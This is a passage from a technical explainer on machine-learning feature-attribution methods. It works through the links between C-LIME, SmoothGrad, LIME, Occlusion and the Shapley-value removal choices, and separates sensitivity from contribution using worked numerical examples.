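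### C-LIME and SmoothGrad tend to the gradient

C-LIME's least-squares fit to the outputs at x + ξ gives feature i the weight

wᵢ = (average of ξᵢ · f(x + ξ)) / σ²

Adding a constant b to the linear model leaves this formula unchanged, because the noise has mean zero. The weight is the covariance between the output and the noise in feature i, divided by the variance of that noise. It uses only outputs of the model, whereas SmoothGrad averages derivatives. Stein's lemma, used earlier without proof, connects the two:

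average of ξᵢ · f(x + ξ) = σ² · average of ∂f/∂xᵢ at x + ξ

To prove it for a single feature, let p be the density of the noise. The normal density satisfies p′(ξ) = −ξ · p(ξ)/σ², so we can replace ξ · p(ξ) by −σ² · p′(ξ) and integrate by parts:

∫ ξ · f(x + ξ) · p(ξ) dξ = −σ² ∫ f(x + ξ) · p′(ξ) dξ = σ² ∫ f′(x + ξ) · p(ξ) dξ

The boundary terms vanish as long as f grows more slowly than p decays. With several features, the same calculation works one coordinate at a time. Dividing by σ² shows that C-LIME and SmoothGrad have the same expected attribution.

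*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proved this equality for normal noise with any invertible covariance matrix. The paper states it for every function, but the integration by parts fails if f jumps. Decision trees and random forests consist entirely of flat pieces and jumps. Their gradient is zero wherever it exists, so SmoothGrad returns zero, while C-LIME fits a slope across the jump. For a step from 0 to 1 at x, that slope is about 0.4/σ, which grows without limit as the noise shrinks.

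If the gradient is continuous near x, its average over a shrinking neighbourhood tends to its value at x. In the running example, both methods give (24, 7 + 6σ²). The two entries are equal when σ² = 17/6, so the ranking flips at σ ≈ 1.68.

A penalty on large weights changes the limit. Agarwal and colleagues show that if the fit adds λ‖w‖² to the average squared error, the solution is the average gradient multiplied by σ²/(σ² + λ). For fixed λ, this factor tends to zero as σ shrinks. With λ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the weights are about 1% of the average gradient, but their ranking is unchanged because they all shrink by the same factor.

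### Robustness and sampling error

Agarwal and colleagues also study how much the explanation can change when the input moves slightly. If the gradient is never longer than G, the expected attribution from either method changes by at most G/σ per unit of distance. They give a bound of G/(2σ), which is too small. For f(x) = |x|, G = 1, so their bound is 0.5/σ, but the SmoothGrad attribution changes at a rate of 0.80/σ at x = 0. Their proof loses a factor of 2 when converting an integral into a distance between probability distributions.

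The dependence on σ is still correct, so a narrower neighbourhood brings the attribution closer to the gradient, but the attribution can then change faster between nearby inputs. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) bounds how much SmoothGrad changes when the network's weights change, with the same factor of 1/σ.

SmoothGrad and C-LIME have different finite-sample guarantees. SmoothGrad's error stays below ε if the number of samples grows like (G/ε)² times the logarithm of the number of features, whatever the value of σ. For C-LIME, the sufficient number of samples grows slightly faster than the number of features and, for small σ, like 1/σ⁶.

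The experiments gave more favourable results. The team trained small neural networks, with 10 units per hidden layer, on simulated data, on financial records of 10,503 Polish companies, and on 12,330 online shopping sessions. With σ = 1, about 100 samples were enough for the two methods to agree closely on all three datasets. The team also compared the explanation of each test input with those of ten slightly altered copies. The largest difference came close to zero as the number of samples grew, and SmoothGrad needed fewer samples than C-LIME.

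On the company data, both methods converged faster when σ was smaller, which is the opposite of what the C-LIME bound suggests. Agarwal and colleagues suspect their worst-case analysis is responsible for the mismatch. It may also arise because the formula in their sample-size proof omits the constant b.

The running example shows how much this matters. At σ = 0.1 with 1,000 samples, the standard errors for x₁ and x₂ are roughly:

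- 0.09 and 0.04 for SmoothGrad
- 0.14 and 0.09 for C-LIME with the constant
- 4.5 and 4.5 for C-LIME without the constant

Without the intercept b, the output of 14 at the centre of the neighbourhood adds noise to the slope estimates, and dividing by a small σ magnifies it. With b, the only noise is the part of f that a linear model can't fit. For a smooth model this part shrinks like σ², so the slopes become more accurate as σ decreases.

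Two features of the experiments limit what they show about small neighbourhoods. On the two real datasets, the team scaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1, so the main tests with σ = 1 used neighbourhoods about as wide as the data. The networks also used ELU, a smooth activation function, so the results don't show what happens at the kinks of ReLU networks.

C-LIME also needs more samples as the number of features grows, because a least-squares fit has no unique solution unless there are more samples than features. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so C-LIME would need more than 150,000 model evaluations to score individual pixels. SmoothGrad computes all the partial derivatives at a noisy input in a single backward pass and gives an unbiased, if noisy, estimate from one sample.

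### Ordinary LIME tends to Occlusion-1

Reducing σ in C-LIME moves the sampled inputs closer to x, but narrowing LIME's kernel only reduces the weight of masks that remove many features. The nearest altered input in LIME still has one feature missing entirely, so the fit never uses information about very small changes.

In the running example, give weight a to the full input, b to each mask that removes one feature, and c to the mask that removes both. The linear model has three coefficients (φ₀, φ₁, φ₂) to fit four outputs. At the best fit, the weighted errors must sum to zero over all masks, over the masks that keep x₁, and over the masks that keep x₂. This forces the errors to be

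k/a for the full input, −k/b for each single removal, and k/c with both features removed

for some number k. In any linear model, the output for the full input minus the two outputs for single removals plus the output with nothing present is zero. For f this combination is 14 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 12, so the errors must account for all of it:

k/a + 2k/b + k/c = 12

Solving for k gives the attribution (12w, 2 + 12w), where

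w = (1/b + 1/c) / (1/a + 2/b + 1/c)

Each feature therefore receives a share w of the 12 that the two produce jointly. Equal weights give w = ½ and so the earlier attributions of (6, 8). If each removal multiplies the weight by r, the formula simplifies to w = 1/(1 + r). As r tends to zero, w tends to 1, so a very narrow kernel reproduces Occlusion-1's (12, 14). LIME ranks x₂ first at every width of this kernel, while the gradient ranks x₁ first.

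The share w also equals the probability with which the equivalent sampler of Tan and colleagues keeps each feature. When a sampler keeps features independently, the least-squares coefficient of feature i is the covariance of its mask with the output, divided by the variance of the mask. That is the C-LIME formula with masks in place of normal noise, and it reduces to

φᵢ = average output with feature i present − average output with feature i absent

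where every other feature is present with probability w. As w tends to 1, the other features are always present and φᵢ becomes the drop in output when feature i alone is removed. So for this type of kernel, without a penalty, the limit is Occlusion-1 for any model and any number of features.

Random sampling is a poor way to reach this limit. With 20 image segments there are about a million masks, and only 21 remove at most one segment. LIME would draw one of those 21 about once in 50,000 samples, whereas computing Occlusion-1 directly takes 21 model evaluations.

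How narrow LIME's kernel is in practice depends on how it measures distance. Tan and colleagues calculate a weight of 10⁻⁷⁰ for a mask that removes half of 20 segments, assuming that distance depends on the number of segments removed. According to *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), the default image version uses cosine distance, which gives that mask a weight of about 0.5 at the same kernel width of 0.25. Tiny weights can therefore explain LIME's instability only in versions with a narrow kernel.

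### Bins and bandwidth in LIME for tables

For tabular data, the standard LIME software adds a step that makes the explanation even less local. It divides each feature's range into bins, by default at the quartiles of the training data. To create a sample, it picks one bin per feature at random and draws a value from that bin. Instead of the value itself, the linear model receives a 1 if the value lies in the same bin as the input being explained and a 0 if it doesn't.

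Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, derived exactly what this procedure returns with unlimited samples and no penalty. Their formula is equivalent to the weighted average output when feature i is in the input's own bin minus the weighted average output when it is in any other bin. Two inputs in the same bins therefore get the same explanation, even if the model's gradient differs between them. If an input crosses a bin boundary, its explanation can change abruptly, so the robustness result for C-LIME does not apply.

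The weight the software gives a sample depends on how many of its features fall outside their original bins. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default bandwidth as √(0.75d) for d features, while *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives it as 0.75√d. Either way, a sample with every feature in a different bin still has a weight of 0.4 to 0.5, so default LIME for tables is close to an unweighted fit over the whole range of the data.

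For a linear model with coefficient λᵢ on feature i, the bandwidth does not affect the attribution. The attribution is λᵢ times the difference between the mean sampled value in the input's bin and the average of the means in the other bins. This difference can be zero, so a feature with a nonzero coefficient can receive zero attribution.

For example, suppose a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the input's value is 0.5. With four bins, the input's bin has mean 2.5 and the other bins' means (−7.5, −2.5 and 7.5) average about −0.8, so the gap is about 3.3. With five bins, the input falls in the central bin, which has mean 0, and the other means also average 0, so the attribution is zero for every value of λᵢ. Garreau and von Luxburg saw this in a simulation with ten features, where every coefficient moved close to zero when the number of bins went from four to five.

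The earlier paper *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) found that the choice of bandwidth can reduce a feature's coefficient to zero. It studied a variant whose weights depend on the actual distance between the sample and the input. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, a bandwidth of 1 gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two derivatives are equal in size. At a bandwidth of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ was zero. Changing the bandwidth shifts the weighted average of the samples, and a feature's coefficient is zero when that average falls exactly in the middle of the input's bin. The paper also shows that the surrogate's prediction at the explained input generally differs from the model's, even when the model is linear and there are many samples.

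For non-linear models, changing the bandwidth can reverse a coefficient's sign even with the default weights, as *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* reports for a model trained on wine data. The paper recommends large bandwidths, partly because it claims that all coefficients tend to zero as the bandwidth shrinks. That claim cannot hold for an unpenalised fit, because the paper's own formula for linear models does not depend on the bandwidth. The coefficients vanish in the paper's plots because those runs used the software's default penalty, which dominates once the sample weights are small enough.

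### LIME on images and integrated gradients

Garreau and Mardaoui analysed LIME for images in a similar way. By default, LIME replaces each removed segment with its average colour. When the bandwidth is large, a segment's attribution is the model's average output with the segment present minus its average output with the segment absent, where each of the other segments is present half the time. A segment of nearly uniform colour can score close to zero even if the model relies on it, because removing it barely changes the image.

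They also considered a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape extends over m segments and removing a segment turns it black, each of these segments gets an attribution of about 1/2^(m−1) when the bandwidth is large. For m = 4, each gets about 1/8, so the attributions sum to about ½, although the output is 1. With the narrow kernel that leads to Occlusion-1, each segment gets 1, and the sum is 4.

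If the model is linear, the surrogate attribution of a segment can be computed by multiplying each pixel's coefficient by the difference between its original and replacement values, then adding up the results. Integrated gradients gives the same total for the segment when the replacement image is the baseline. Garreau and Mardaoui therefore tested whether the two methods stay close for real networks. For 1,000 images per dataset, they took the five highest-scoring segments from each method and divided the number in both lists by the number in at least one list.

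| Network | Images | Overlap of top 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 |
| 4 to 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.81 to 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet challenge | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet challenge | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet challenge | 0.35 |

Choosing segments at random would give an overlap of about 0.05. An overlap of 0.35 means the methods share two or three segments out of five, so they are related but can't substitute for each other on large networks. The near-perfect score came from a network that was only 35% accurate.

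The paper concludes that the link holds for models that are smooth enough. The link fails for random forests, whose integrated gradients are zero everywhere. But smoothness alone is not sufficient, because the running example is a polynomial, which is as smooth as a function can be, and integrated gradients gives (8, 6) where equally weighted LIME gives (6, 8).

The theory gives little practical guidance on how many samples image LIME needs. The paper's bound on the sufficient number includes a factor of e^(4/ν²), where ν is the bandwidth. At the default bandwidth of 0.25, this factor is about 6 × 10²⁷, while the software draws 1,000 samples. In tests on handwritten digits, 1,000 samples were enough to match the predicted coefficients, so the bound is far too high for those cases, but it doesn't guarantee that 1,000 samples are enough for others.

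### Choosing a width

None of these results determines which width to use. *Green LIME* (2025) says that choosing a reasonable width is difficult or impossible when the shape of the model's decision surface is unknown, which is the usual reason for wanting an explanation. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists variants that choose the width automatically, including OptiLIME, which seeks a balance between stable explanations and an accurate fit. Sarpong and Commey treat locality as a modelling assumption about which altered inputs are relevant, and on that view no procedure can find the correct width from the model alone.

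*Beyond Linear Surrogates* introduces HF-LIME, which samples from a ball and fits a non-linear surrogate. At LIME's default width, its fits had smaller and less variable errors than LIME's on a diabetes dataset and a wine dataset. Since HF-LIME changes both the sampling and the surrogate, the comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from better sampling. A non-linear surrogate also lacks the single weight per feature that made the linear fit an attribution.

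### Kinks in ReLU networks

Many neural networks use the ReLU activation function, max(0, t), which has slope 0 for negative t and slope 1 for positive t. A ReLU network is therefore linear within each of many regions, and its gradient jumps at the boundaries between them. The output is continuous, so Stein's lemma still applies and C-LIME still equals SmoothGrad in expectation, but the limit as the neighbourhood shrinks changes.

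For f(x) = max(0, x), the SmoothGrad attribution is the probability that x + ξ is positive. At the kink, x = 0, this probability is ½ for every σ. The gradient does not exist there, and software conventionally returns 0. SmoothGrad also needs more samples at the kink, because its standard error with n samples is 0.5/√n for every σ, whereas for a smooth model the standard error shrinks as σ does.

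Inputs rarely lie exactly on a kink, but many lie near one. At x = 0.1 the gradient is 1, while SmoothGrad gives 0.54 for σ = 1, 0.84 for σ = 0.1 and almost exactly 1 for σ = 0.01. SmoothGrad is close to the gradient here only when the noise is small compared with the distance to the nearest kink. In a large network that distance may be tiny, so SmoothGrad at the noise widths people use can be far from the gradient, even though it converges to the gradient as σ shrinks to 0.

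Kinks don't affect LIME's own limit, Occlusion-1, which depends only on the model's outputs and exists for any model. Less is known about LIME's coefficients at intermediate widths. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes work in progress on computing them for continuous piecewise-linear functions, which include ReLU networks. It reports that this work leads to impossibility results like those the paper proves for local Shapley values.

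## What it means to remove a feature

LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion-1 all use the model's output with some features missing. But a model trained on 20 features can't run on 19, so each method has to put something in place of a missing feature.

### Additive feature attribution

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, was an earlier attempt to unify these methods. It defines an additive feature attribution method as one whose explanation is a linear function g of the mask. A mapping h turns each mask into an input that the model can run on. Six existing methods have this form: LIME, DeepLIFT, LRP and three methods based on the Shapley value.

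Lundberg and Lee claim that, for a given mapping h, the Shapley value is the only attribution of this form with three properties:

- Local accuracy: g equals the model's output when all features are present.
- Missingness: a feature that is already absent from the input gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that feature i adds at least as much to every subset as before, its attribution does not fall.

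The claim also needs symmetry, which requires equal attributions for features that play interchangeable roles. Lundberg and Lee had dropped this condition as redundant, but *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample that adds the features in one fixed order and credits each with the change it makes. This method has all three properties, but in the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + 6·x₁²·x₂ at (1, 2) with a zero baseline, adding x₁ first gives (0, 14) instead of the Shapley value (6, 8).

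A consistent method must give two models the same attributions if their outputs match under every mask, because each feature then adds the same amount in both. The model x₂ + 6·x₁·x₂ has the same four outputs as the running example (0, 0, 2 and 14). Integrated gradients gives (6, 8) for this model and (8, 6) for the running example, because the two models differ at inputs between the baseline and x. Integrated gradients is therefore complete but not consistent in this sense.

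Two methods can share the additive form and still give different attributions. Any d numbers and a constant define a function of this form, so the form alone rules out no attribution. Local accuracy constrains only their total. LIME's regression need not satisfy that constraint, while DeepLIFT satisfies it but gets its coefficients from a propagation rule. According to Lundberg and Lee, LRP is DeepLIFT with every unit's reference activation fixed at zero, so it compares the prediction with a different reference. They report that LIME and DeepLIFT give different values from SHAP, and they take their theorem as a reason to prefer SHAP.

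They also asked people recruited online to divide credit in simple stories. In one, a sickness score was 5 with either a fever or a cough alone, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, the Shapley value gives each symptom 1, the average of +5 when it is added first and −3 when it is added second, whereas Occlusion-1 would give each symptom −3. Across the two stories in the study, people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This is some evidence for the Shapley way of dividing credit, but it doesn't help with missing features, because people were told the score for a patient without a cough, while a loan model gives no score for an application without a salary.

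### Three choices behind 26 methods

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, make the treatment of missing features an explicit part of every method. They describe 26 existing methods by three choices:

- The removal operation, such as setting absent features to zero.
- The model behaviour, which is the quantity the method tracks as features disappear, such as the prediction or the model's loss.
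- The summary technique, which turns the results for many subsets of features into one score per feature or a short list of important features.

| Method | Removal operation | Model behaviour | Summary technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Average over the conditional or marginal distribution | Prediction | Shapley value |
| KernelSHAP | Average over the marginal distribution | Prediction | Shapley value |
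| LIME (images) | Default values | Prediction | Fitted linear model |
| LIME (tables) | Random values from other bins | Prediction | Fitted linear model |
| Occlusion | Zeros | Prediction | Drop when one feature is removed |
| RISE | Zeros | Prediction | Average output when the feature is present |
| Permutation test | Average over the marginal distribution | Loss on a dataset | Change when one feature is removed |

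A permutation test measures how much worse a model does on a whole dataset when one feature takes its values from other rows. Its scores therefore apply to the dataset rather than to one prediction.

Occlusion and RISE differ only in the last column. In the running example, Occlusion gives (12, 14). RISE gives (7, 8) because it averages the outputs with each feature present, which are 0 and 14 for x₁ and 2 and 14 for x₂. Since RISE doesn't subtract the average output with the feature absent, it would give 4 even to a third feature that the model ignores.

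Because the three choices are independent, Covert and colleagues can arrange the methods in a grid of removal operations and summary techniques. Each empty cell is a possible new method. The grid also shows that some methods with different names differ only slightly. For instance, SHAP and PredDiff can use the same removal operation and explain the same quantity, but PredDiff removes one feature at a time instead of computing Shapley values.

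Strictly, a removal operation should produce an output that does not depend on the removed values. *Explaining by Removing*, the longer version of the same work, identifies two techniques that break this rule. Blurring part of an image leaves large shapes visible. The tabular version of LIME replaces a removed value with one from a different bin, so the replacement still depends on the original value's bin.

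Pure gradient methods fall outside the framework and are not among its 26 methods. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change and doesn't compare the prediction with the output when a feature is absent. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline, but it moves all the features towards x together, so no point on its path has some features at full value and others at the baseline. Local function approximation covers both gradients and integrated gradients. Of the methods in the table above, the two frameworks share only LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion. DeepLIFT and LRP belong to Lundberg and Lee's additive class but to neither of the two later frameworks.

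### Three value functions

For methods that explain the prediction, the removal operation determines the value function v(S). Three versions account for most of the debate.

Single-baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, x′ elsewhere)

Marginal: v(S) = average of f(x_S, X′ elsewhere), with X′ drawn from the data

Conditional: v(S) = average of f(X) over inputs X from the data with X_S = x_S

The baseline Shapley value uses the single-baseline version. The marginal version takes absent features from randomly drawn rows, regardless of the values of the features in S. The conditional version also averages over the data, but only over inputs that share those values. Sarpong and Commey call the marginal version "interventional" because it sets some inputs without changing the others in response.

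The name SHAP is used for all three versions. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional version. To make them computable, they assume the features are independent, which turns the conditional version into the marginal one. If they also assume the model is linear, they can replace the average over many rows with a single input made of each feature's average. KernelSHAP in the standard software uses the marginal version by default, so its output usually differs from SHAP values as the paper defines them.

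Marginal and single-baseline removal can disagree even when the model depends on only one feature. Take f = x₁² with x₁ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and explain the output at x₁ = 1. Single-baseline removal with the baseline at the mean replaces x₁ with 0, so x₁ gets an attribution of 1² − 0² = 1. Marginal removal averages x₁² over the distribution, which gives 1, so x₁ gets 1 − 1 = 0.

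Methods also differ in whether they draw absent features together or separately. Quantitative Input Influence, one of the three Shapley methods in Lundberg and Lee's class, draws each absent feature separately, whereas KernelSHAP draws whole rows. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the two methods' attributions can differ even in their sum. Suppose two binary features are always equal, each pair (0, 0) and (1, 1) occurs half the time, and f = x₁·x₂. The average output is 0.5 over whole rows but 0.25 over separate draws. At the input (1, 1), the attributions are (0.25, 0.25) with whole rows and (0.375, 0.375) with separate draws.

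### A feature that the model ignores

The main disagreement is between marginal and conditional removal. Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, both features are standard normal with correlation 0.8, and the input is (1, 1). The model never uses x₂.

Marginal removal draws values for x₁ without regard to x₂, so the output with only x₂ present is the overall mean of x₁, which is 0. Conditional removal draws x₁ only from inputs with x₂ = 1, so the output is the mean of x₁ among those inputs, which is 0.8.

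| Features present | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under marginal removal, x₁ adds 1 whether it arrives first or second and x₂ adds 0, so the Shapley attribution is (1, 0). Under conditional removal, x₁ adds 1 if it arrives first but only 0.2 if it arrives second, for an average of 0.6. Feature x₂ adds 0.8 if it arrives first and 0 if it arrives second, for an average of 0.4, so the attribution is (0.6, 0.4).

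With correlation ρ, the conditional attribution is (1 − ρ/2, ρ/2), which equals the marginal attribution at ρ = 0 and approaches an even split as ρ approaches 1. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that marginal and conditional Shapley values are the same whenever the features are independent. Sarpong and Commey add that the two value functions agree only under independence. This is true as a claim about all models and inputs, but the two functions can agree in a particular case even when the features are dependent. For f = x₁² at (1, 1) with ρ = 0.8, the average of x₁² given x₂ = 1 is 0.8² + 0.36 = 1, the same as the marginal average, so both versions give (0, 0).

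The credit for x₂ comes from combining conditional removal with a particular summary technique. Removing one feature at a time from the full input gives x₂ no credit, because x₁ still determines the output.

| Summary technique | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature from the full input | (1, 0) | (0.2, 0) |
| Add one feature to the empty input | (1, 0) | (1, 0.8) |
| Shapley value | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) |

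The drawback in the first row is that the attribution of x₁ falls from 1 to 0.2 because x₂ almost replaces it. It would fall to zero if the two features were copies of each other. *Explaining by Removing* warns that correlated features can each get a score near zero even if they matter a great deal together.

### The case against conditional removal

Sundararajan and Najmi object that conditional removal can credit features the model never uses. They trained a linear model on records of 442 patients to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features. The fitted model used only three: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional Shapley values still gave non-zero attributions to the other seven, while the single-baseline version gave them zero. If an auditor requires a model to ignore some feature, conditional attributions can wrongly suggest that a compliant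 model uses it.

A feature's attribution can also fall when its value rises, even if the model's output rises too. In another of their examples, f = 100x₁ + x₂ and the data consist of three equally common inputs, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The conditional attribution of x₂ is about 16.1 at (1, 0) but about −7.9 at (1, 1). This happens because x₂ = 0 occurs only together with x₁ = 1 in these data, so it signals a high output. A reader comparing the two attributions could wrongly conclude that increasing x₂ lowers the output.

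They also say that conditional attributions are not linear, meaning that the attributions for a sum of two models need not equal the sum of the attributions. This criticism is weaker, because in their example they consider only one feature when scoring each of two one-feature models, but both features when scoring the sum. If both features are considered throughout, the attributions add up. The shared feature gets 11.25 for one model, 2 for the other and 13.25 for their sum.

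The conditional version is also hard to estimate. The obvious method is to average the model's output over rows of data that share the known values. But with continuous measurements, often no other row shares even one value with the patient being explained. Fixing any one feature then leaves only that patient, so whichever feature is added first gets the entire difference from the average, and every feature ends up with an equal share. Sundararajan and Najmi report that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data is enough to produce this result. Treating patients as matching when their values are close avoids the problem, but the attributions then depend on how close the values must be.

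They propose the baseline Shapley value and prove that it is the only method that satisfies completeness, linearity, symmetry, zero credit for unused features and two conditions about rescaling and increasing features. The result applies once someone has picked a baseline, and they regard that choice as useful flexibility. For a rejected loan applicant, the baseline could keep the applicant's own age, so that the explanation credits only things the applicant can change. When no baseline is clearly better than the others, they suggest averaging over many, which is marginal removal.

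Marginal removal also has a causal justification, for which *Explaining by Removing* cites Janzing and colleagues. A model's inputs cause its output, and one can set any input to any value without affecting the others. Suppose x₁ is a patient's blood pressure and x₂ is their weight. Losing weight may well lower the patient's blood pressure, but typing a different weight into the software does not change the blood pressure already entered. On this view, v(S) should describe what the software does when someone changes its inputs, so for f = x₁, x₂ has no effect.

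### Inputs the model has never seen

Marginal removal gets this answer by evaluating the model at combinations of values that rarely or never occur. With correlation 0.8 and x₁ fixed at 1, about one in six replacement values for x₂ is below −1, compared with only about one in 700 among real inputs with x₁ = 1. A fixed baseline can produce inputs that are as unrealistic or more so. Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge that the single-baseline version would mix black pixels with pixels from the original photograph.

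This does no harm for f = x₁, since its formula is known everywhere. A trained model has learned its behaviour from data, and nothing in training constrains what it does far from them. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are identical in every real input, with mean 0, and consider the models

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + c·(x₁ − x₂)

The models make the same predictions on all real inputs, whatever the value of c. But their marginal Shapley values at (1, 1) are (1 + c, −c), which gives (1, 0) for c = 0, (0, 1) for c = −1, and (11, −10) for c = 10. Someone who can choose c can therefore produce almost any division of credit without changing any prediction on real inputs.

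Conditional Shapley values are (½, ½) for every c. They do not depend on the model's behaviour outside the data, so this kind of manipulation does not affect them. But they also cannot distinguish a model that uses x₁ from one that uses x₂, a difference that would matter as soon as the two features stopped varying together.

### The case for conditional removal

*Explaining by Removing* defends conditional removal with an argument from probability. Most models estimate either the probability of an outcome Y or its expected value, given all the features. It is then natural to read v(S) as the same estimate given only the features in S. The laws of probability connect the two:

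E[Y | x_S] = average of E[Y | X] over inputs X with X_S = x_S

The model supplies E[Y | X], so the right-hand side is the conditional value function. The paper proves that conditional removal is the only removal operation compatible with a given data distribution. In the worked example, someone who knows only that x₂ = 1 should expect an output of 0.8, but marginal removal gives 0.

Some other removal operations are compatible with distributions that differ from that of the data. Drawing each feature separately would be correct if the features were independent, and using a fixed baseline would be correct if every input equaled the baseline. TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for tree models, weights the branches of each tree by the share of training data that follows them, a rule that is not compatible with any distribution.

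If the model is as accurate as the features allow, conditional removal measures how much information each group of features carries about the outcome. Researchers can therefore use it to study the world through a model, for example to find which genes carry information about a type of cancer.

The argument is valid, but it assumes that v(S) represents a prediction from partial knowledge. Anyone who wants v(S) to describe how the model responds to changed inputs can reject that assumption. The paper concedes that conditional removal can make features the model doesn't use look important, and that other removal operations may be better for users interested in how the model computes its predictions.

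The two sides disagree about whether giving credit to an unused feature is a flaw. Suppose x₂ is a protected attribute such as age, and the model uses only x₁, which is correlated with it. Sundararajan and Najmi would consider the 0.4 for x₂ a false alarm. *Explaining by Removing* considers such credit useful for detecting bias, because it can reveal that a sensitive attribute influences predictions through other features. Both readings are correct about the number, which measures x₂'s association with the prediction, not whether the model uses x₂. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen et al., 2020) argues that the choice between the two approaches depends on the application.

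*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), by Kumar and colleagues, takes neither side. It argues that Shapley-based explanations generally fail at their purpose because the game-theory setup introduces properties that people would not expect from an explanation, and it recommends them only in narrow settings where the result has a clear interpretation. The difficulty with removal extends beyond Shapley values, because any method that compares outputs with features missing, including Occlusion and LIME, must either evaluate the model on unlikely inputs or let correlated features stand in for one another.

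Conditional removal also requires a way to estimate the averages. One option is to train a second model, called a surrogate (different from the linear surrogates in LIME), to predict the original model's output on the full input when random groups of features are blanked out. If it is trained with squared error, the best surrogate returns the original model's average output among inputs that share the visible features, which is the conditional value function. Another option is to train a separate model for every subset of features, but that requires 4,096 models for only 12 features.

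### Mixing removal and summary choices

*Explaining by Removing* also reports experiments on 80 of the grid's combinations, 68 of them new, using three datasets.

One experiment compared 30 kinds of explanation for each of 256 people, using a model that predicts from 12 features whether a person earns more than $50,000. Replacing removed features with default values or uniformly random values produced very different explanations from the other removal methods. Drawing replacement values from whole rows and drawing each feature's value separately gave nearly identical results, and both were fairly close to the results from the surrogate and the separate models. The researchers' explanation is that either the features in these data depend only weakly on one another or the model doesn't capture the dependence. The choice between marginal and conditional removal evidently had little practical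 effect here.

Among the summary techniques, RISE's average output was the clear outlier, as expected for a score that doesn't subtract anything. Shapley values were close to Banzhaf values.

The differences were larger for a network that classifies handwritten digits. Here the explanations scored each pixel's effect on the model's loss. Replacing pixels with zeros gave every black pixel a score of zero, because the replacement left it unchanged. But the empty space at the top of a 4 distinguishes it from a 9, and the explanations from most of the other removal operations reflected this.

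The team then tried to measure which explanations were best. The deletion test removes pixels from most to least important and records how much the loss rises. Running it requires choosing how to represent a removed pixel. The team ran it on 100 digits with three choices: zeros, the surrogate, and a new model trained with missing pixels. The table gives the scores of Shapley-value explanations, where higher is better.

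| Removal operation in the explanation | Test with zeros | Test with surrogate | Test with new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10.29 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Marginal | 6.80 | 1.45 | 1.78 |
| Surrogate (conditional) | 4.44 | 3.15 | 3.73 |

The ranking reverses completely between the first two tests. Each test favours the explanation that removes pixels the way the test does, so neither can show which removal operation is right. Scores are comparable only within a column because each test produces the model's output differently.

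A model trained with missing pixels also learns to approximate conditional averages, so the team warns that the third test still favours conditional removal, even though no explanation in the table uses the new model. The test also measures how much information the pixels contain, rather than how the original network used them.

The same caution applies to the third dataset, which covers 510 breast cancer patients and 100 genes. The team scored the genes for the dataset as a whole and trained new models on the top 1 to 20. Models trained on the genes chosen by the surrogate with Shapley values performed best overall. This supports conditional removal for finding informative genes, but retraining can't show which genes the original model relied on.

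## Sensitivity, contribution and loss: which quantity is being explained

Choosing how to remove features still leaves open which number to explain. Attribution methods report three different quantities:

- Sensitivity is the change in the output per unit change in a feature.
- Contribution is the change in the output that a feature accounts for, relative to a baseline.
- Loss-based scores measure how much a feature adds to the model's accuracy.

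The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME measure sensitivity. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, Occlusion-1, LIME and SHAP measure contribution.

### Two investments

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a linear model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, so the model predicts $115,000. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, which ranks the second investment first. With a baseline of zero, the contributions are $105,000 and $10,000, which ranks the first investment first. (The paper prints the second contribution as $1,000, but its total requires $10,000.)

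This model is fully known, and both rankings are correct. A person needs the sensitivities to decide where to put another dollar and the contributions to find out where the $115,000 came from.

When a model is linear, the contribution methods agree with one another, but they can still rank features in the opposite order from sensitivity methods. Ancona and colleagues give an example of this, which contradicts their claim that the two kinds of attribution converge only when the model is linear.

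Sensitivities depend on units. If we measure x₂ in thousands of dollars, its sensitivity rises from 10 to 10,000, but its contribution stays the same. Contributions depend on the baseline. If the baseline is an investor who put $100,000 into the first investment and nothing into the second, the contributions are $0 and $10,000.

Sensitivity and contribution can also have opposite signs. Suppose a higher salary always raises a loan score, and an applicant earns less than average. The sensitivity to salary is positive, but salary's contribution relative to the average applicant is negative. By the sign agreement measure of Krishna and colleagues, the gradient and SHAP would disagree here, even for a linear model.

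People often mistake one quantity for the other. Sarpong and Commey report that published papers have interpreted an attribution φᵢ as the change in the prediction if feature i increased by one unit. Under that interpretation, one extra dollar in the first investment would return $105,000.

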